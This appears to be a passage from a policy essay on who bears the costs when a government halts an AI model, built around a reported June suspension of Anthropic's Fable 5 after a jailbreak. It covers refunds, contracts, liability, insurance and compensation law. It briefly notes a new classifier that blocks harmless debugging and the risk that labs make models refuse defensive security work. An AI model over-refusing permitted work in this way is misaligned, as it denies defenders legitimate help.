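Under the FRONTIER Act, as the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) summarises it, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The company would first get notice and a chance to repair the fault, unless the danger was too close to allow this. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only if they made a new finding. The company could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary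 would have to justify the order.

This is much better than the June procedure, but 45 days is a long time for a preliminary judgement, at least twice as long as the entire June suspension. At the invented costs used earlier, a mistaken 45-day stop would cost $960 million, compared with $100 million for one that ended after two days. The cost of a mistake would therefore depend heavily on how quickly the Secretary had to hold the hearing. The FDA's two days may be too short for a difficult technical dispute, but a week would probably be enough to rerun a reported jailbreak on several models.

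Officials should also be able to restore a model without proving it safe. In the worked example, each further day of a stop costs $20 million and prevents $500 million of harm if the danger is real. After the initial cost, extending the stop is worthwhile only if the danger is at least 4% likely. If a partial review lowers the estimated probability from 12% to 3%, officials should restore the service, even though the review hasn't ruled out the danger.

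The Commerce Department imposed the June controls and, after its own review, decided when to lift them, Fox Business reported. This makes some practical sense, because the department knew what had worried it. But an official who lifts an order early may seem to admit that it was a mistake, and one who controls the model's return can ask for concessions unrelated to the original danger. Before it got Fable 5 back, Anthropic promised early access to future models. That promise may be good policy, but it did not fix the flaw Amazon had found.

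The FRONTIER Act would limit such bargaining by requiring the Secretary to state in each order the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to rescind the order once the company met those conditions or the risk had passed.

The FAA also lifted its own order on the 737 MAX, but more openly. It published the proposed repairs for public comment in August 2020 and allowed flights to resume in November, 20 months after the grounding. European regulators did their own review and did not allow flights until January 2021. A laboratory could not survive many stops of that length, and a new filter takes far less time to check than a redesigned aircraft. But when a model returns, CAISI could still publish what it tested and found, leaving out details that would help attackers.

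## Who bears the cost

Good evidence and a prompt hearing make mistaken stops rarer and shorter, but people still lose money whenever a model goes offline, starting with its customers. If a dangerous model stays online, an attacker may use it against a hospital that has never been a customer. Customers know what they have lost and can complain immediately, while the hospital may never learn which model the attacker used. Anyone deciding whether to stop a model will therefore hear much more about the losses from stopping it than about the harm from leaving it online.

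### What Fable 5's users lost

Anthropic had promised to include Fable 5 in its paid plans until 22 June, according to Tech Times' *US Government Pulls Anthropic's Fable 5 Offline* (2026), so subscribers lost the last ten days of the offer. Some had just bought a more expensive plan to use the model. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June if they cancelled by 20 June.

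According to Tech Times, some users who had upgraded to Max, the top plan, said Anthropic offered to refund only part of the price difference and would not let them return to their old plan. Others said the company denied them refunds because they had cancelled too quickly. Anyone who had subscribed through Apple's App Store had to ask Apple for a refund. These individual complaints do not show how common the problems were.

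When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic included it for another week, for up to half of each subscriber's weekly usage. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* pointed out that this gave subscribers about 11 days in total instead of the 14 originally offered. After a backlash, Anthropic extended the period to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026). Subscribers ended up with about 16 days, but the days in July were of little use to those who had needed the model for a June deadline.

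Business customers had more work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised them to find every internal tool and automated process that could send requests to either model. Some software adopts a supplier's newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. The firm also told customers to check, before switching, whether a substitute met their data rules and promises to clients. Because Anthropic's other models kept running, many businesses probably lost staff time and some quality rather than a whole service. A company built around Fable 5, as Legion LegalTech said it was, could lose much more.

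### What the contracts promise

Anthropic seems to have refunded more than its contracts required. Under its consumer terms, payments are non-refundable except where the law or the terms provide otherwise, and Anthropic accepts no liability for suspending the service. It limits any other claim to the last six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater.

A subscriber's chance of a refund also depends on where they live. According to Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*, customers in Britain and the European Economic Area may get a refund within 14 days of purchase, reduced for what they have used. A subscriber in Paris who signed up on 9 June to try Fable 5 could still request this refund when the model became unavailable, while one in Chicago depended more on the company's goodwill.

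Anthropic bars businesses from claiming lost profits or the cost of buying a substitute, which are the main losses a stop causes. A business can end the contract at any time, which saves it future fees but does not compensate it for lost clients.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement lets the company suspend service when the law requires it. Fees are generally non-refundable, and a customer that has committed to a minimum spend normally still owes it. However, OpenAI promises to refund prepaid fees for unused services if it has to end the contract over a claim that the service infringes someone's intellectual property. It could reasonably promise the same refund after a government order, since the customer is no more to blame for the order than for an infringement claim.

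Cloud companies often promise a minimum level of availability and give credits when they miss it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* makes those credits the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy". On most Google Cloud services, the credits range from 10% to 50% of the month's fee for the affected service, according to the consultancy Redress Compliance. A customer that pays $10,000 a month for a service would get at most $5,000 off later bills, even if the outage cost it a client worth ten times as much. Tech Jacks Solutions warns that such agreements typically don't cover government-ordered suspensions.

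Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, such as a refund of prepaid fees or release from a minimum commitment, but smaller ones usually have to accept the standard contract. Insurance may not cover their losses, because many business interruption policies exclude losses caused by a government order.

### Rules that make banks prepare

Since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). If a bank relies on an outside supplier's technology service for a critical or important function, it must have a tested plan for leaving that supplier and identify alternatives. It must also consider whether it depends too heavily on one company. Its contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves.

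Suppose a French bank uses Claude to help detect fraudulent payments. The promised transition period would not have helped the bank in June, because Anthropic could not have kept serving it without breaking American law. A second American model would be only a partial backup, since the American government could restrict both. The bank might keep an open model on its own servers, or keep its older fraud software and the staff who know how to use it. Either would cost money every year, even in years without an interruption.

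DORA limits the damage from a stop mainly by making the bank pay for preparations in advance, which is probably sensible when the bank's own customers would otherwise suffer. It does not make the supplier compensate the bank. EU authorities can also supervise the most critical suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

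The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Who pulls the plug* (2026), tells British companies in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure to expect regulators to ask about their dependence on a single foreign AI provider. It suggests that they plan for losing a model at 48 hours' notice or less, and in June they had no notice.

### Defenders and partners abroad

Security specialists objected to the order within two days. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

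The signatories argued that a model must recognise insecure code to write secure code, so officials should not treat that ability as an offensive capability. They said other models could reproduce Amazon's result, and that Chinese open models were only months behind the best American ones. They disagreed among themselves about whether AI needs regulation, but wanted any regulation to involve scientific evaluations and democratic rule-making, give companies time to repair faults, and impose no more restriction than public safety required.

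The letter's two main points are in tension. If other models are nearly as good at finding flaws, defenders lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable, but if Fable 5 was much better, attackers might have gained something from it too. Mishcon de Reya makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which had advertised the model's dangerous potential and then called the jailbreak trivial. The signatories can fairly answer that Amazon's report covered a few easy tasks, while defenders also use the model for harder ones, but in that case other models' success on Amazon's tasks proves little about how dangerous Fable 5 is.

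Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restrictions create an imbalance because defenders obey them and attackers do not. Stamos feared more lasting harm, telling Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Laboratories might then make future models refuse such work to avoid another order. Anthropic's new classifier is a small example, since it blocks more harmless debugging than before.

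Many of the signatories run or work for companies that use these models, so they were speaking partly as customers. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, sided with the government. He called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning", according to the law firm Steptoe. The people who depend on those systems would suffer if the government waited and the danger proved real.

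Defenders outside the United States had to wait longer to regain Mythos 5. Selected American institutions regained it on 26 June, while Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign Glasswing partners on 30 June.

Even a delay of a few days can matter, because banks and power companies in different countries often run the same software. An American company that finds a flaw first can repair its own systems and report the flaw to the maker, and everyone benefits once the maker publishes a repair. But the repair also shows attackers where to look, so a foreign company that is slow to install it may be in more danger than before. The American government restored access to American institutions first, as one would expect. This protected them sooner and left some of the risk with foreign partners, who had no say in the order.

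American laboratories may also lose revenue later if foreign customers leave. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argues that those customers now have good reason to do so. Such losses are hard to measure and would not appear in any estimate of what the 18 days cost.

### When a laboratory leaves a model running

Suppose an evaluator warns a laboratory that its model helps people break into hospital networks. The laboratory does nothing, and a month later a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital. The criminal should pay for the damage, but he probably can't, or nobody can find him, so the hospital and its patients may sue the laboratory.

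In the United States they could claim negligence, arguing that the laboratory's failure to take reasonable care caused their injury. The laboratory would reply that the criminal caused it. This defence usually fails when reasonable care would have included guarding against that kind of crime. Some states also bar companies from blaming the AI itself, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava told TechTarget. California has had such a rule since January 2026.

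Causation is harder to establish. Bhargava says it is complicated to prove because lawyers have to work out how the model, the data and the company's controls interacted. If the criminal could have got the same exploit from another model, the laboratory can also use the marginal risk argument and say that the hospital would have suffered the attack anyway. If several laboratories leave similar models running, each may be able to make this argument, and the hospital may recover nothing.

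A warning would still help the plaintiffs considerably, because the laboratory could no longer claim it had no reason to foresee the danger. It could also expose the laboratory to punitive damages, which California allows against a company that consciously disregards other people's safety. The classic example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford's own crash tests had shown the weakness. A jury awarded a badly burned teenager $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. The woman who sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's account could make a similar argument, since she alleges that the company's own system had flagged him and that she later warned the company.

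Ignoring a warning is different from investigating and rejecting it. Anthropic tested Amazon's technique on other models and concluded that it added little. If someone had later sued over an attack, those tests would have helped show that the company had taken reasonable care. A laboratory that ran only easy tests, or kept no record of its reasons, would have a much weaker defence.

The EU makes some of these claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. If a defect or causal link is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it. The person normally has three years to sue, and the right expires after 10 years, or 25 for injuries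 that emerge slowly. The directive also removes the old €500 minimum for property damage and member states' option to cap a producer's total liability at €70 million or more.

A company can escape liability under the directive if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the company controlled the product. A laboratory controls a model while hosting it, so it would probably lose this defence from the day an evaluator correctly warned it of a defect. A court must also consider any recall or safety intervention when it decides whether a product was defective. A laboratory might therefore hesitate to withdraw a model in case that looked like admitting a defect, but leaving the model up after a warning would usually be riskier.

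Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a patient injured by the attack might recover damages, but the hospital would need another legal basis. Fable 5 came out in June, so the new rules would not apply to it unless Anthropic later modified it substantially.

### Insurance for AI losses

Insurers may pay some of these losses, but they have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability cover, effective January 2026. A business whose insurer adopts them may itself have to pay for harm caused by a chatbot's answer.

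Laboratories have trouble buying enough insurance too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. A single incident causing $1 billion of damage, the lower threshold in OpenAI's governance framework, would exceed even the $300 million figure.

A warning can reduce this cover further. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the company expected, and an insurer may refuse to pay if the laboratory hid a known problem when it bought the policy. California also forbids companies to insure against punitive damages. The laboratory would then have to pay from its own money, which gives it a strong reason to take the warning seriously. If it cannot pay, the victims or their own insurers bear the loss.

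### Security for a wrongful injunction

A laboratory may also withdraw a model and later learn that it was harmless. American courts offer a partial remedy if an injunction forced the withdrawal. Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the party that wins a preliminary injunction or temporary restraining order must give security, often a bond from an insurance company. The judge sets an amount to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrongful. If an appeals court decides the judge should not have granted the injunction, the laboratory can claim against the bond.

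The bond usually caps what the laboratory can recover, and the Supreme Court said in *W.R. Grace v. Rubber Workers* (1983) that without a bond there is no claim for damages. Judges have considerable freedom over the amount and often set it low when the plaintiff has little money or is defending a public interest, because otherwise only rich plaintiffs could get an injunction. The woman in San Francisco could hardly have promised OpenAI millions, and locking one account cost the company almost nothing.

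Rule 65(c) exempts the United States and its agencies from giving security. In Florida's state courts, a judge may also excuse the state from posting a bond. If Uthmeier won his injunction against OpenAI and later lost on appeal, the company might therefore recover nothing. Even if the state posted a bond, a business customer that lost access to the model would have no claim on it, because the bond protects the party under the injunction.

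### Compensation from a government

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Whether closing a business counts as taking it depends heavily on how the government does it. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), officials had seized and run a coal mine to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made the government pay for some of the losses. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had closed for nearly three years during the Second World War. Officials had wanted the miners and equipment to be used to mine more useful metals, but had never taken over the gold mines.

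A stop like the one in June resembles the closed gold mines more closely. Commerce did not run Fable 5 or take its weights, and Anthropic could still use the same computers for other models. A court judging a temporary restriction would normally weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. An 18-day suspension of some of a company's products would probably fall well short of a taking. Commerce could also repeat that nobody has a vested right to foreign trade.

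Owners are even less likely to be compensated in an emergency. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the army had destroyed oil facilities in Manila to keep them from advancing Japanese troops. The government paid the owners for the fuel and equipment that the army used, but the Supreme Court held that they had no constitutional right to compensation for the destroyed facilities. Officials who feared that Fable 5 would help a foreign military would rely on the same reasoning, though they would need stronger evidence of a threat than the army needed in Manila, where enemy troops were already approaching.

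Customers are even less likely to be compensated. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the buyer's contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. The same rule would apply to a company with a contract to use Fable 5.

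US law generally protects the government from negligence claims when officials were making a policy judgement, and decisions about national security are among the clearest examples. If a court later found the order unlawful, it could set the order aside without awarding damages.

Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to compensate for damage that its institutions cause unlawfully. The claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and actual damage caused directly by that breach. An ordinary mistake about a difficult technical question would rarely be serious enough.

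It can be hard to prove that a regulator's error caused a company's losses. The European Commission blocked the French manufacturer Schneider Electric's merger with Legrand in 2001, and the EU's General Court annulled the decision the next year. Schneider claimed about €1.66 billion. In 2009 the Court of Justice agreed that the Commission had seriously breached the company's right to be heard, but allowed compensation only for the cost of taking part in a reopened merger review. An AI laboratory could face the same obstacle if the Commission ordered it to withdraw a model without a proper hearing. If the Commission could lawfully have ordered the same withdrawal after a proper hearing, the missing hearing may not have caused the lost revenue.

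### The same ten-day stop in three versions

Suppose a model goes offline for ten days because of an alarm that proves false. Under the invented figures used earlier, the stop costs $260 million in total. Before refunds, the laboratory loses $80 million and its customers lose $180 million. The laboratory then refunds $30 million in fees, although its contracts do not require it to.

If the laboratory ordered the stop itself, it ends up losing $110 million and its customers lose $150 million. If a court ordered the stop at a private company's request and required a $50 million bond, the laboratory can recover that amount after winning on appeal. If the US government ordered the stop and no court finds a taking, nobody repays the laboratory or its customers.

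| Who ordered the stop | Laboratory's final loss | Customers' final loss | Loss to whoever sought or ordered the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $110 million | $150 million | Already counted as the laboratory's loss |
| Court, for a private plaintiff | $60 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| US government | $110 million | $150 million | Nothing |

Customers lose the same amount in all three cases, although they had no part in the decision. The private plaintiff is the only outsider who pays for a mistake, and only because the judge did not waive the bond. The government, which can affect the most people at once, has the least money at stake.

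### The dispute over compensation

Supporters of compensation say it would make officials more careful. A department that can impose a $260 million loss without paying any of it has little financial reason to choose a three-day stop over a ten-day one, or to prepare a narrower order. Supporters also appeal to fairness. The Supreme Court wrote in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that the government should not make a few people bear burdens that belong to the public. If everyone benefits from a cautious stop, taxpayers should arguably share its cost.

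Opponents answer that officials would also become slow to act. An official who must justify a large payment may wait for another test, and an attacker can do permanent damage in the meantime. Officials already face little legal risk if they leave a dangerous model running. If the law made them pay only for stopping a harmless one, it would encourage them not to act.

Both arguments assume that the cost affects the official. The US Treasury usually pays court judgments against the government from a permanent fund, so Commerce's own budget might not shrink. In that case, compensation would affect the department's behaviour less than either side expects, though a large public payment could still embarrass the people responsible.

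What counts as a mistake also matters. Officials who are right to stop models when the danger is 10% likely will still find that nine out of ten stops were false alarms. On the invented figures, ten such stops of ten days each would cost $2.6 billion, and the one that was needed would prevent $5 billion of harm, so society could compensate everyone and still benefit. But if every false alarm led to a payment and a public accusation of error, few officials would order even the stops that were worth making. Whether officials are accused of error, at least, should depend on what they knew when they acted and whether they checked it promptly.

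Another danger is that laboratories would take less care if the government repaid their losses after a stop. They might release models earlier and spend less on safeguards. American farm policy deals with a similar problem when bird flu breaks out. The Department of Agriculture destroys infected flocks and pays farmers for the birds that were alive when it decided to destroy them, but not for birds that had already died. Farmers therefore gain by reporting an outbreak early. Since the end of 2024, many farmers who have had one outbreak must also pass an audit of their precautions to qualify for payment after another.

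A compensation scheme for AI could pay a laboratory only if it had reported the flaw promptly and kept adequate safeguards. It could pay customers on easier terms, since they did not design the model or decide to stop it. Refunding fees and reasonable switching costs would be much cheaper than covering all lost profits, and officials could estimate the bill before they acted. A government already in a dispute with a laboratory could deny payment by calling its safeguards inadequate, so an independent body would be a better judge of them than the department that ordered the stop.
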